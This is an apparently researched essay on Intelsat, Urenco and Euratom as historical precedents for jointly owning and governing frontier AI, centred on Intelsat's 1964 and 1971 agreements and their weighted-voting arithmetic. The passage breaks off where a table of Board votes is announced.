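# Intelsat, Urenco and Euratom as precedents for multinational control of frontier AI

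## What it means to put a national technology under multinational ownership

A multinational consortium is an organisation or company that several states, or bodies they name, jointly own and govern. Three such bodies took on technologies that governments treated as strategic during the Cold War. Intelsat built the first global system of communications satellites. Urenco enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, was meant to give Western Europe a common nuclear industry. Some researchers have recently returned to these precedents because they are considering a similar body for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training them. They ask whether ownership and control of a powerful technology can pass from one leading state to several, and on what terms.

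Governments that worry about a technology can also leave it in national hands and inspect it. The choice between inspection and joint ownership goes back at least to 1946, when the United States proposed the Baruch Plan for atomic energy. The Acronym Institute's *Multinational Alternatives and Nuclear Nonproliferation* describes the plan as the earliest and most far-reaching proposal of its kind. It would have moved dangerous nuclear activities into international ownership instead of leaving them in national programmes subject to inspection. The Soviet Union opposed the plan, and it was never adopted. The distinction still matters because an inspector can report that a government has misused its own plant, while a co-owner may have the power to stop the misuse, although owning a share may bring little real control.

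### Five things that partners can share or withhold

Knowing that several states own a technology reveals little about who controls it. IAEA (2005), the report of an expert group that the International Atomic Energy Agency convened on shared nuclear fuel plants, compared possible arrangements by where the plant stood, how much of the technology the partners could learn, and how deeply they took part, from only buying the output to joint research and construction. A slightly different division, which suits satellites and AI as well as uranium, separates legal title, votes, day-to-day management, technical knowledge and physical possession. A state can have any one of these without the others.

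Under Intelsat's founding agreement of 1964, which appears in the UK government's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), the signatories owned the satellites "in undivided shares" in proportion to what each had paid. The signatories were governments, or the telephone bodies and companies they named, and each owned a percentage of every satellite. This gave a member a return on its capital but did not give its engineers control over operating the satellites.

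Voting rights often follow ownership, as they did in Intelsat, where a signatory's vote equalled its investment share, but they don't have to. According to Urenco's *Governance*, the British and Dutch governments each hold a third of the company, and two German utilities, E.ON and RWE, hold the remaining third between them. The German government is not a shareholder, but the UK government's *Agreement between the United Kingdom of Great Britain and Northern Ireland* (1971), known as the Treaty of Almelo, gives it one of three equal votes on a Joint Committee that supervises exports, secrecy and the transfer of centrifuge technology.

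Urenco's own board manages the company, and the Joint Committee has no part in daily operations. In Intelsat's early years, the manager was the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), an American company that was also the American signatory. COMSAT prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, handled the tenders and operated the system, while a committee of the members set policy and approved the larger decisions. Drafting the options for the committee gave COMSAT influence beyond its formal votes.

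The IAEA group distinguished four levels of technical knowledge: full access, know-how for assembly and maintenance, know-how for operation, and none. Its clearest case of ownership without knowledge was Eurodif, an enrichment company in which France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran originally invested. The plant was in France. Each investor was entitled to a share of the enriched uranium in proportion to its investment, but only France held the sensitive technology.

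Intelsat gave its members more access to technology, though less than later summaries suggest. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) lists free access to all inventions, technical data and information among the benefits of membership. The contract clause in the 1964 agreements was narrower. It covered only inventions and data that arose directly from Intelsat's contracts, excluded rockets and launching, and allowed royalty-free use only for Intelsat's own satellite system.

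Euratom shows that one party can own a material while another possesses and uses it. Under Article 86 of the European Union's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016), the Community owns the special fissile material (plutonium, uranium-233 and enriched uranium) that its members produce or import and that falls under its safeguards. Article 87 gives whoever properly holds the material an "unlimited right of use and consumption", subject to the treaty's other obligations, and Article 89 leaves any gain or loss in its value with the holder. A power company therefore keeps the fuel, burns it and bears the financial risk, while the Community has the title and an entry in a special account.

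These five things are harder to separate in a working plant than on paper. The IAEA group thought that a multinational team would make it harder for anyone to divert material, provided its members did not collude, but that wider access to sensitive technology raised the risk of it reaching people who should not have it. A foreign engineer in the control room could both check the host and leak the technology. Eurodif's founders dealt with this by telling their partners nothing about the technology, while Urenco's founders gave one another access and tried to keep everyone else out.

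### How far the three bodies fit the question

| | Intelsat | Urenco | Euratom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founded | 1964, on provisional terms; permanent terms from 1973 | Treaty signed 1970; company formed 1971 | Treaty signed 1957, in force 1958 |
| Members | 19 countries on the first list; open to all members of the International Telecommunication Union | United Kingdom, West Germany, Netherlands | Six Western European states at first; now the 27 EU states |
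| What the partners owned | Satellites and the facilities that controlled them | Enrichment plants and centrifuge technology | Special fissile material |
| Who supplied the technology | Mainly the United States | The three partners | Largely the United States, alongside national programmes |
| Present status | Privatised in 2001; part of the satellite company SES since 2025 | Operating, with plants in four countries | Treaty still in force |

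Of the three, only Intelsat began with one country putting its own technology under multinational ownership. The United States had a long technical lead in communications satellites and, according to Forethought, COMSAT had ordered the first Intelsat satellite before the other countries signed anything. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but concluded that they could not. The United States could have gone ahead alone, but chose to have partners for largely political reasons. It kept 61 per cent of the original investment shares in 1964, leaving 39 per cent for its partners.

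Urenco is a weaker fit because none of its founding countries was handing over a technology in which it led. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had each worked on the gas centrifuge, a fast-spinning machine for enriching uranium, but the United States and the Soviet Union dominated the field. The three countries pooled what they had, mainly for economic reasons, according to the IAEA group. A centrifuge industry that served only one country's reactors would have provided a secure supply, but at an uncompetitive price. The case bears most directly on whether partners of roughly equal standing can run a sensitive technology together and keep it secret from others.

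Euratom fits least well, because the United States, the leading nuclear state, never joined. It was a European pool that relied heavily on American reactors and enriched fuel, and its members kept their national programmes. The treaty's first article gives the Community the task of creating conditions for the speedy growth of nuclear industries, so restraint was not its main purpose. Euratom is still a useful test of common title, because it had the largest gap of the three bodies between what it claimed to own and what it held.

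Their fates differ just as widely. The Luxembourg operator SES completed its purchase of Intelsat on 17 July 2025 (SES, 2025), under an agreement that SES had valued at $3.1 billion in cash. Urenco's *Annual report and accounts 2025* lists more than 2,700 employees and a yearly capacity of 17.2 million separative work units, the standard measure of enriching effort. Euratom's Supply Agency is the only body that can sign contracts to supply nuclear material in the EU. The European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* puts its staff at 17, so holding a legal monopoly over contracts evidently takes far fewer people than operating plants.

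### Satellites, enrichment plants and AI models

Some of these differences come from the treaties and some from the technology. A geostationary satellite picks up a radio signal from one ground station, amplifies it and sends it to another, which may be on a different continent. It orbits about 36,000 kilometres above the equator in exactly the time the earth takes to turn, so it appears to stand still and antennas on the ground can keep a nearly fixed aim. Satellites in lower orbits move across the sky, and a network of them needs more satellites and more expensive ground stations.

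Intelsat's members jointly owned only the satellites and the facilities that tracked and commanded them. The ground stations belonged to local owners. Even a dominant United States therefore had a reason to bargain, since a telephone call to Brazil needed a station in Brazil. The stations also depended on Intelsat, because they could not use the satellites without its committee's approval. Nobody can seize a satellite in geostationary orbit, so the nearest equivalent to possession is control of the command link.

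Enrichment has no such natural division. Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need around 3.5 per cent, and weapons usually use about 93 per cent. To raise the proportion, operators turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and spin it in centrifuges. The heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall, leaving the gas near the axis slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each centrifuge adds so little, plants pass the gas through long chains of them, called cascades.

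A plant that makes reactor fuel raises concerns about bombs because enriching uranium to reactor grade is more than half the work of enriching it to weapons grade. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, 7 are uranium-235. If none of the 7 is lost, enrichment to reactor grade removes 800 of the other atoms, and reaching 93 per cent requires removing only about 192 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 and the effort per atom is not constant, but the IAEA group's figures support the same conclusion. Starting from commercial reactor-grade uranium takes less than half the enrichment work, and less than a fifth of the feed material, that starting from natural uranium would. An operator can use the same machines for both by rearranging the cascades or putting the product through again.

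The usual response is safeguards, a system of accounting and inspection meant to detect the diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Euratom has its own system, set out in its treaty. Operators declare the basic technical characteristics of their installations and keep records of the material they handle. Inspectors must have access at all times to the places, data and people they need. If someone refuses them access, the European Commission can ask the President of the Court of Justice for an order, and the President must decide within three days. The system does not cover material that a state is specially processing for defence, or has placed in a military establishment after such processing.

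Inspecting a declared plant addresses only part of the danger. The IAEA group also identified the risk that a state might use know-how from a declared plant to build an undeclared one. Counting uranium at the first plant would not reveal the second, so inspectors also want wider rights to look for undeclared activity, and Urenco's governments guard the centrifuge's design as well as the uranium it enriches.

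Frontier AI also needs an expensive plant, but its product behaves differently. A model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, computers run examples and tasks through the model, measure the error in its output, and adjust the numbers slightly to reduce it. They repeat this an enormous number of times, and the final numbers are called the model weights. The specialised chips and data centres that do this work are called compute, and a leading training run has long cost more than universities can afford. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that a training run in 2030 could use 10<sup>29</sup> arithmetic operations, which would be another ten-thousandfold increase.

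The finished weights, however, are a file, and anyone who copies them has the model, although running it still takes chips. The original owner loses nothing visible, whereas a uranium enrichment plant can weigh its stock to check whether any is missing. Developers who want to keep the weights to themselves offer access through an API, which lets customers send requests and receive answers while the model stays on the developer's machines. Others publish the weights. Even then, *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out, they may hand over a finished model without the data and compute that another group would need to produce one. A partner with API access, a partner with the weights and a partner able to train the next model are in very different positions, but a communiqué might describe all three as having "access to frontier AI".

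Private companies now do most of this work. According to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), no single organisation controls the whole chain from chips to models to their use. In a multinational consortium for frontier AI, several states, or companies they named, would jointly own some of the data centres and the models trained there, and would decide together what to train and who could use it. Their agreement would have to deal with each of the five things separately. For example, one member might own a tenth of the enterprise and never hold a copy of the weights, while another with a smaller share could physically seize them because the data centre was on its soil.

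Allies would have more to offer, and more to withhold, in bargaining over frontier AI than they had over Intelsat. The United States needed foreign ground stations for Intelsat, but it could build a satellite without foreign technology. For AI, as Forethought notes, it relies on chip production by TSMC in Taiwan and on equipment from ASML in the Netherlands. Both are chokepoints, inputs that few suppliers control and that others need in order to act independently. The US government also has less to share at the outset. Congress created COMSAT in 1962 with a mandate to build a satellite system with other countries. The companies that train frontier models began with no such mandate and answer to their own investors, so governments would first have to buy, commandeer or contract for what they proposed to share.

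## Intelsat under American control, 1961 to 1969

The American government committed to an international satellite system before it had consulted the countries that would join. In April 1961, two days after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, President Kennedy asked aides how the United States could win the space race. Forethought traces the satellite programme to Vice President Lyndon Johnson's reply, which recommended a Moon landing and a global system of communications satellites. Kennedy announced both that May. The United States was behind the Soviet Union in human spaceflight but ahead in communications satellites, so satellites offered the quicker success.

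Officials also wanted the system to serve developing countries. They hoped it would spread American culture and turn newly independent states away from both communism and their former colonial rulers. Sole American ownership would have worked against this aim, since the United States wanted other governments to see the system as a cooperative venture.

The remaining motive was domestic. AT&T, which carried almost all international telephone calls from the United States, told the Federal Communications Commission in the summer of 1960 that it planned its own global satellite system. Its engineers were working on medium-altitude satellites, which needed the more expensive kind of ground station. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, so AT&T had little commercial reason to reach poorer countries. The State Department also disliked the idea of a telephone company negotiating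 with foreign governments on such a politically important matter.

Forethought argues that the United States steered the technology towards geostationary satellites by making the project multilateral, partly because its military preferred them. Documents from 1964 suggest the choice was less settled. In a letter to President Johnson, published in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, Congressman Chet Holifield described a Pentagon plan for medium-altitude satellites and warned that a geostationary system would not meet the military specifications. COMSAT did not expect to choose between the two types until September 1965. The international project prevented AT&T from making that choice alone, but sharing ownership did not determine the orbit.

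The United States also did not need its partners' money. The 1964 agreements put the cost of the satellites and their control facilities at $200 million, and COMSAT raised about $196 million from its first share sale in June 1964. But it did need customers and ground stations abroad. Leonard Jaffe, who worked on NASA's early satellites, recalls in COMSAT History's *Leonard Jaffe* that NASA and AT&T had already asked Europeans to provide stations for experiments with the Telstar and Relay satellites. He credits that programme with first bringing together the countries that later formed Intelsat.

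### A private company with two jobs

American departments disagreed about who should own the system. The State and Justice Departments preferred public ownership, while the Defense Department wanted a private company because it expected legislation to take longer. The US Congress settled the matter in the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, which authorised a for-profit company that would not be a government agency but gave the government several ways to influence it.

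COMSAT sold half of its first ten million shares to the public and half to 163 communications companies, including AT&T. Each group elected six directors, and the President appointed three more with the Senate's consent. All fifteen had to be American citizens. The Federal Communications Commission regulated the company, and NASA launched its satellites at cost. The Act required the President to supervise COMSAT's dealings with foreign governments so that they served the national interest. COMSAT had to notify the State Department of any foreign business negotiation, but the department's role was to advise, and to help if COMSAT asked.

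COMSAT supplied the American capital and cast the American votes as the United States' signatory, and it also spent all the members' capital as Intelsat's manager. The partners paid their contributions to COMSAT in dollars or a convertible currency, and COMSAT signed the contracts in its own name. The members shared the cost of its management fee, which their committee had to approve, but COMSAT held 61 per cent of the committee's votes. It had some reason to keep the fee low, because it also bore 61 per cent of the costs and so paid most of the fee itself.

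The agreements gave the partners some ways to check COMSAT's work as manager. COMSAT needed the committee's approval for the launch programme and for any contract above $500,000. It had to give any representative the information needed for the job and let committee members inspect its accounts. The committee could also choose technicians nominated by the signatories to help assess designs, but COMSAT had to agree to each choice. These rights were useful for scrutiny, but they did not give the partners a staff of their own that could draw up a rival proposal.

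### Europe negotiates as a bloc

The American government kept the first round of talks small and avoided the United Nations, where it expected pressure for one vote per country and feared the Soviet Union would cause delay. Western Europe was the main opponent because several of its governments had cable and radio networks to protect. According to Forethought, the United States insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan as a counterweight, and their votes turned out to matter a great deal.

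Before a meeting with 22 European governments in Rome in February 1964, American officials set out their aims in the State Department's *Position Paper for the United States Delegation*. They wanted a single global system that reflected American leadership and was running as soon as possible. They judged that American bargaining power "may well be at its peak" during the early years, while the United States had a monopoly on rockets and communications technology. Europe was several years from launching a communications satellite on its own rocket and many years from a competing system. The officials expected the Europeans to accept COMSAT as temporary manager if they received assurances about the permanent organisation.

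European governments could have remained customers by leasing channels on the first satellite. Some had shown interest in doing so, and the State Department considered leasing simpler and more favourable to American control. European interest in investing revived largely because Britain indicated that it was willing to put in money. Unlike a lease, investment gave the Europeans a claim to take part in design and management. French officials told the Americans that strong national interests were at stake and that France would not treat satellites as only a telecommunications matter.

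The Europeans set up a conference to form a common policy for the American talks, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *European Conference on Satellite Communications*. COMSAT wanted to deal with countries one at a time. In March 1964 Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, proposed informal bilateral sessions on its behalf, but the Europeans insisted on negotiating together. Chayes's *Memorandum From the Legal Adviser (Chayes) to the Under Secretary of State* shows the irritation this caused. Pressing COMSAT to give way would get the department blamed for whatever followed, at a time when most of Congress wanted it to stay out. A week later Chayes told the Europeans that an American delegation would arrive on 6 April. Forethought considers talks with a bloc faster than a series of bilateral negotiations, and therefore better for the United States, but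 COMSAT evidently did not think so at the time.

European objections also complicated a Pentagon plan to use COMSAT's system for military communications. The European conference called the plan a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly refused to join a system that reserved half its capacity for the American military. Chayes thought a looser agreement might still be possible. This suggests that the Europeans could affect American plans when the United States wanted their participation, even though they could not build the satellites.

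The Soviet Union agreed in February 1964 to discuss a global system. Chayes recommended holding the talks in June, by which time the European negotiations would be far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". At the talks in Switzerland, the Americans explained why they thought the pioneer of the technology would inevitably have the main influence in the early years, according to Tubby's *Telegram From the Embassy in Switzerland to the Department of State*.

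Western Europe could not credibly threaten to build a rival system, but it could still bargain over how long its weak position would last. The American negotiators got control of the provisional arrangements and, in return, promised a conference on permanent ones. Both sides expected the technical gap to narrow in the meantime. Hansard (1966) records that by May 1966 the British government and its partners were studying how Europe could acquire its own communications satellite technology, although a European satellite would still depend on American launchers for some years.

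Delegates initialled the draft agreements in Washington in July 1964, subject to their governments' approval (Hansard, 1964). The main agreement needed only two governments to bring it into force, and it took effect on 20 August, the day it opened for signature and a little over six months after the Rome meeting.

### The vote arithmetic

The negotiators set each signatory's investment share, or quota, from estimates of its international telephone traffic and its domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres. Including domestic calls raised the American quota because of places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico. *Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1965) lists all nineteen quotas. The United States had 61.0 per cent, Britain 8.4, and France and West Germany 6.1 each. Western Europe had 30.5 per cent in total. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan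 2.0, for a combined 8.5 per cent.

A signatory needed a quota of at least 1.5 per cent for its own seat on the committee. Ten of the nineteen had smaller quotas and had to form groups to be represented. The committee was supposed to seek unanimity. If it failed, it decided ordinary matters by a majority of the votes cast, so COMSAT could decide them alone. But COMSAT could not hold a meeting alone, because a quorum required representatives with at least 8.5 votes in addition to COMSAT's.

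Fourteen kinds of decision could pass only if the members in favour had a combined vote at least 12.5 points greater than that of the largest member, COMSAT. These included the type of satellite, the main budget categories, large contracts, launches, the charges for using the system and COMSAT's fee. COMSAT started with 61 points, so the threshold was initially 73.5. The other members together had only 39, so they could not pass any of these decisions without COMSAT, and COMSAT needed at least 12.5 points from them.

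Western Europe could therefore block an important decision if its countries voted together. Canada, Australia and Japan could give COMSAT only 8.5 of the 12.5 points it needed, so the other 4 had to come from Europe's 30.5. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply them alone, and Italy (2.2) and Switzerland (2.0) could supply them together.

On some of these decisions, a united Europe could only delay the United States unless Canada, Australia or Japan joined it in opposition. If the committee had not agreed within sixty days on the type of satellite for the basic global system, the margin fell from 12.5 to 8.5. The same rule applied to budgets, contracts and launches for the first satellites and the basic global system, but not to later improvements. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5 votes, so with all three on its side the United States could proceed after sixty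 days without any European votes. Britain had 8.4 votes, 0.1 too few to supply the margin alone.

New members would reduce everyone's quota in proportion, but the UK government's text of the agreement limits new members' combined original quotas to 17 per cent. The founders would therefore keep at least 83 per cent of their original shares. The United States' share, which the treaty's annex sets at 61.0 per cent, could fall no lower than 61.0 × 0.83 = 50.6 per cent. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 per cent, but this would make the minimum 49.9 per cent, not the 50.5 per cent it reports.

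The difference between 50.6 and 49.9 per cent matters for ordinary decisions, because at 49.9 all the other members together could have outvoted COMSAT. It does not affect the American veto over important decisions. If the United States held *x* per cent and everyone else opposed it, the others could have passed an important decision only if 100 − *x* was at least *x* + 12.5, which requires *x* to be 43.75 or less. Even after full dilution, the American share was almost seven points above that threshold.

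The table below shows how many votes different partners could add to the American share, first with the original membership and then with newcomers holding the full 17 per cent.

| Partners voting with the United States | Added votes in 1964 | Sufficient for | Added votes after full dilution | Sufficient for |
|---|---:|---|---:|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | Neither margin | 7.0 | Neither margin |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | 8.5 only | 7.1 | Neither margin |
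| France and West Germany | 12.2 | 8.5 only | 10.1 | 8.5 only |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Both margins | 12.0 | 8.5 only |
| All of western Europe | 30.5 | Both margins | 25.3 | Both margins |
| All newcomers | – | – | 17.0 | Both margins |

Dilution would have reduced the American share while giving the United States more partners to choose from. After full dilution, the newcomers alone could supply the 12.5 points needed on top of the American vote, and western Europe's 25.3 per cent could no longer block a decision. Europe would lose its veto much earlier, once countries outside Europe had joined with about 4.4 per cent between them. Together with Canada, Australia and Japan, they would then have the 12.5 points. Forethought's statement that important decisions required some European votes is correct for the original nineteen members, but not for the larger membership that the agreement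 was written to attract.

The margins required under weighted voting meant that COMSAT needed support from some of the allies for the most important decisions. No particular ally was guaranteed influence, however, because COMSAT could look for votes elsewhere.

### What the members received

Members received satellite service and a return on their investment. The committee was to take their quotas into account when it allotted capacity. It set a charge for each unit of satellite use, high enough as a rule to cover running costs, gradually recover the capital and pay the investors for supplying it. It credited the capital part of the charge to members in proportion to their quotas, so France, with 6.1 per cent of the investment, was due 6.1 per cent of that money however much it used the satellites. A member whose share of use exceeded its quota was in effect paying the others for the use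 of their capital.

Access to technology was more limited. Members could use inventions from Intelsat's own contracts royalty-free. They could use a contractor's existing inventions only where the new work depended on them, and on "fair and reasonable terms", which could include payment. Neither provision covered contracts that COMSAT had signed before the agreement opened for signature. One of these was the April 1964 contract with the American company Hughes for Intelsat's first satellite, Early Bird. The partners had to pay their share of what COMSAT had already spent on the system, but COMSAT promised only to use its best efforts to give them the technical data from jointly financed earlier work.

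Governments also hoped to win work for their own industries. Under the agreement, the committee and COMSAT were to spread contracts roughly in line with quotas, but only where competing bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. The American lead was so large that this condition would often exclude European firms. Hughes built the first, second and fourth series of satellites, and another American company, TRW, built the third. The contract for the fourth series, which COMSAT awarded in October 1968, provided for extensive subcontracting to foreign firms.

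The system worked and was in service quickly. NASA launched Early Bird on 6 April 1965, less than eight months after the agreement took effect, and commercial service began on 28 June. The satellite raised telephone capacity across the Atlantic by nearly two-thirds and provided the only live transatlantic television. Ten days before commercial service began, it carried traffic when an undersea cable failed. COMSAT initially charged American carriers $4,200 a month for the American half of a telephone circuit to western Europe, and cut its rates substantially in April 1967.

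Intelsat achieved global coverage later than the negotiators' target of late 1967. In October 1966 the first satellite of the second series failed to reach its intended orbit and could provide only a limited service. Regular satellite service over the Pacific began only in 1967. In September 1968 the rocket carrying the first satellite of the third series went off course, and a safety officer destroyed it. A satellite that entered service over the Indian Ocean on 1 July 1969 completed the coverage, nineteen days before the first Moon landing. By then Intelsat had grown from nineteen prospective members to about 68.

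### Unanimity and the power to propose

Forethought reports that the committee made most of its decisions unanimously. This is weak evidence that the members governed by consent or that their unequal votes mattered little, because every representative knew the voting arithmetic before a discussion began. A small member that expected to lose had little reason to force a vote, and even a united western Europe knew that on some matters it could delay a decision by only sixty days.

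COMSAT also decided much of what the committee considered, because as manager it drafted the proposals. A partner with enough allies could reject a proposal, but it then usually depended on COMSAT to prepare another. For smaller contracts, COMSAT chose the supplier itself unless the committee directed otherwise. A record of unanimous votes therefore does not rule out extensive American control.

It is also consistent with the partners having some influence. COMSAT needed their votes on important matters and their cooperation on the ground, so it had reason to adjust proposals before making them. The foreign subcontracts in the 1968 award may be an example. Such concessions would not appear in the voting record, so a better test of the partners' influence would be how often COMSAT changed its plans after hearing objections. The partners' formal powers were clearly limited from 1964 to 1969.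 They could sometimes stop COMSAT, but they could not outvote it, or replace it as manager without its consent. Their main chance to change this was the renegotiation the United States had promised, which opened in Washington in February 1969.

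## Renegotiating Intelsat, 1969 to 1973

The 1964 agreements set the promised conference a target of 1 January 1970 for permanent terms to take effect, but left open what those terms would be. *INTELSAT Conference Issues* (Doyle, Miller and colleagues, 1968), a set of briefing papers by American officials, pointed out that the interim arrangements would continue until new ones replaced them. If the talks dragged on, COMSAT would keep its votes and its job as manager.

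Under the agreements, Intelsat's committee was to consider whether to continue the consortium on the same lines or set up a permanent international organisation with a general conference and an international staff. Switzerland's delegate quoted this provision on the third day of the INTELSAT Plenipotentiary Conference, according to its *Committee I* (1969). By then the committee had unanimously recommended an assembly, a governing body and a management body. The members still had to settle how much power each body would have and how long COMSAT would remain manager.

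### What the members wanted

COMSAT had made the first American proposals in October 1967. Under these, investment shares would be based on each member's use of the satellites, votes would be based on investment, and important decisions would need two-thirds of the votes. American officials expected the United States to have more than a third of the votes for at least three to five years, enough to block any important decision. In 1968 they also suggested that no member should hold more than half.

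By November 1968, Doyle, Miller and other US officials had concluded that permanent arrangements with an American veto "are not obtainable", because the Europeans and probably others would object too strongly. They then considered what they could get in return for giving it up, such as an assurance that COMSAT would remain manager for a set number of years.

The officials saw two ways for the United States to give up its veto. It could accept fewer votes, or it could keep its votes and accept a rule that a few members could never block a decision alone. The officials much preferred the rule, because it let the United States use all its votes to pass measures. They thought a ban on vetoes by any two members would do little harm, because the United States could almost certainly find at least two others to side with it.

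In October 1968 Western European governments, negotiating through the same joint conference as in 1964, proposed that no single country, nor the two or three largest investors together, should be able "to prevent or impose a decision" by weighted votes. They also wanted the gap between the largest and smallest votes to be narrower than the gap between the largest and smallest investments.

Nearly every member that submitted a proposal on management accepted that only COMSAT could handle the technical work, but they objected to one signatory managing the whole organisation while also voting on its own plans. Japan, Canada, Australia and Britain suggested an international secretariat for some of the administration and a single contractor, presumably COMSAT, for the technical side. The European paper proposed that international civil servants should gradually take over everything, although the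 Americans had heard that Britain, Italy, Spain and Belgium did not feel bound by the paper.

The United States wanted "the maximum degree of U.S. control of and through the Manager" that its partners would tolerate. In December 1968 Doyle, Miller and colleagues sketched a fallback close to the Japanese proposal. They thought the United States could not risk going further and letting international civil servants run the technical operations. They expected the Europeans to accept this eventually, partly because the Europeans had complained about the management of their own joint rocket and space research organisations.

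Developing countries had shown little concern about the manager and cared more about representation. Thirteen Arab countries, for example, had needed to pool their quotas to get one seat on the interim committee. In June 1968 the United States had suggested that any five members should be able to share a seat, whatever they had invested. Kuwait wanted to change the investment shares themselves, dividing 40 per cent equally among the members and 60 per cent according to use. The figures it circulated in March 1969 put the American share of expected 1970 traffic, excluding domestic traffic, at 31.6 per cent. Under Kuwait's formula, this would have given the United States an investment share of 19.6 per cent.

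Malaysia worried most that rich countries would move their profitable traffic to regional systems, and the dispute over this continued after the conference. Canada wanted an organisation that was international in its staff and structure as well as its membership, but accepted that some functions might need a long transition.

The Americans' own plan for smaller members was to give them an assembly. In *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a memorandum to the head of the American delegation, the Office of Telecommunications Management said that members without a voice on the governing body could "develop some sense of participation" there. It compared the assembly to a shareholders' meeting and warned that it might become too powerful if governments attended, since votes might not depend on how much each member used the satellites. Doyle, Miller and colleagues were prepared to give the assembly anything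 that added to its prestige, as long as the governing body kept the basic decisions.

### Twenty-seven months of talks

When the conference opened on 24 February 1969, Intelsat had 67 members by Switzerland's count, about half the membership of the International Telecommunication Union. American officials had planned to give each government one vote at the conference, because they expected the partners to treat any proposal for weighted voting as proof that the United States meant to dominate Intelsat.

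Leonard Marks, the first head of the American delegation, hoped to finish in a single meeting, but the talks took 27 months. William Scranton, a former governor of Pennsylvania, succeeded Marks during 1969, and Scranton's deputy, Abbott Washburn, took over at the end of that year. The other delegations soon elected Washburn to chair the whole conference. In *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (Seavey 1985), an oral history for COMSAT, Washburn credited Japan and Australia with the main breakthrough. Their delegations put together a package of solutions, which Washburn dated from memory to May 1970, and the conference adopted it. Several disputes remained until a "mini-package" settled them in May 1971.

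Japan and Australia were well placed to broker a deal because they had taken a position on management between the American and European proposals. The final agreement followed the compromise they had favoured in 1968, with an international officer handling administration and COMSAT serving as technical contractor.

COMSAT's representatives sat on the American delegation beside officials from the State Department and the Federal Communications Commission. Washburn remembered COMSAT's chief negotiator, John Johnson, as a hard bargainer who accepted a defeat and went on to the next point. Washburn inferred that COMSAT's chairman took the outcome as a personal defeat, but never heard him say so. The delegation took disputes it could not settle to a senior State Department official, U. Alexis Johnson, and once to the White House.

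It is uncertain how close COMSAT came to refusing the deal. Seavey told Washburn that Alexis Johnson's memoir described doubts, lasting almost until the signing, about whether COMSAT's board would authorise it. Washburn remembered no real doubt after May 1971 and thought COMSAT's managers had recognised that the organisation had to evolve. But Washburn was recalling events fourteen years later and had chaired the conference that produced the deal, so he may have remembered COMSAT as more willing than it was.

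Of the 79 member states, 73 approved the text in May 1971, four abstained and none voted against, according to a note to Nixon's *Remarks to the International Telecommunications Satellite Consortium Plenipotentiary Conference*. Governments could sign from 20 August. The agreement would take effect sixty days after two-thirds of the interim members, holding at least two-thirds of the quotas, had accepted it. The ratification record in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) shows that Jamaica signed on 14 December 1972, sixty days before the agreement entered into force on 12 February 1973. By then the interim terms had lasted more than three years beyond the target date. Italy and West Germany did not complete their ratifications until the summer of 1973.

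### Four organs

The new Intelsat was a legal person and took over ownership of the satellites from the signatories. Each signatory now held a financial interest in the organisation, equal to its investment share of the organisation's value. The interim consortium had been able to act only through a member, COMSAT, as the Belgian Chamber of Representatives noted in its ratification papers. France and Switzerland had wanted legal personality partly to keep American regulators out of Intelsat's decisions, after the Federal Communications Commission intervened in the programme for the third series of satellites.

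The agreement divided the work among four organs, and no organ could interfere with the powers of another.

| Organ | Who sat in it | How it voted | Main powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembly of Parties | All member governments, normally every two years | One vote each; two-thirds for matters of substance | Amending the treaty, confirming the Director General, advising on general policy |
| Meeting of Signatories | All telephone bodies and companies that invested, every year | One vote each; two-thirds for matters of substance | General rules on charges, capacity and ground stations; raising the capital ceiling |
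| Board of Governors | About 20 governors, plus up to five for regional groups; at least four meetings a year | Weighted by use | Satellite design, contracts, budgets, charges and operations |
| Executive organ | Permanent staff | None | Management under the Board |

The treaty called the Assembly the principal organ, but the Assembly could only give views and recommendations on general policy. The Meeting of Signatories set general rules on charges and capacity, but only when the Board recommended them. The Board alone chose satellites and approved contracts. This was close to what the American officials had hoped for in 1968, except that governments sat in the Assembly and could decide some matters there, including the structure of the permanent staff.

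Smaller members also gained seats on the Board. A signatory with a large enough investment share had its own governor, and others could combine their shares to reach the minimum. Negotiators kept the American idea of a seat for any five members, but required the five to come from the same region and allowed no more than two such seats per region and five in all. These governors could speak and vote, but the combined vote of the members they represented might be very small.

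### The arithmetic of Article IX

A governor's votes depended on how much the signatories he represented used Intelsat's satellites. International traffic counted, as did domestic traffic across the high seas or another country's territory, such as calls between California and Hawaii. Domestic traffic over exceptional natural barriers could count if the signatories approved. Other domestic traffic raised a member's investment share but gave it no votes, so a large country could not gain votes by moving its ordinary domestic calls onto the satellites. This rule was a compromise. Canada and Switzerland had argued in 1969 that domestic traffic should not affect investment shares at all.

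No governor could cast more than 40 per cent of the total vote. Any excess was divided equally among the other governors. Suppose the United States was entitled to 50 per cent on a board of 25. The extra 10 points would be divided among 24 governors, giving each about 0.4. A governor with 10 per cent would rise to 10.4, while one with 0.3 per cent would rise to 0.7, more than double. Sharing the excess in proportion to use of the system would have given most of it to the larger partners.

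The Board had to seek unanimity, as the interim committee had. If it failed, there were two ways to pass a substantive decision:

- at least four governors voted for it and together held two-thirds of the total vote; or
- all the governors except three voted for it, whatever their combined weight.

On a board of 25, the second route required the support of 22 governors. The next table shows the effect with the United States at the 40 per cent maximum.

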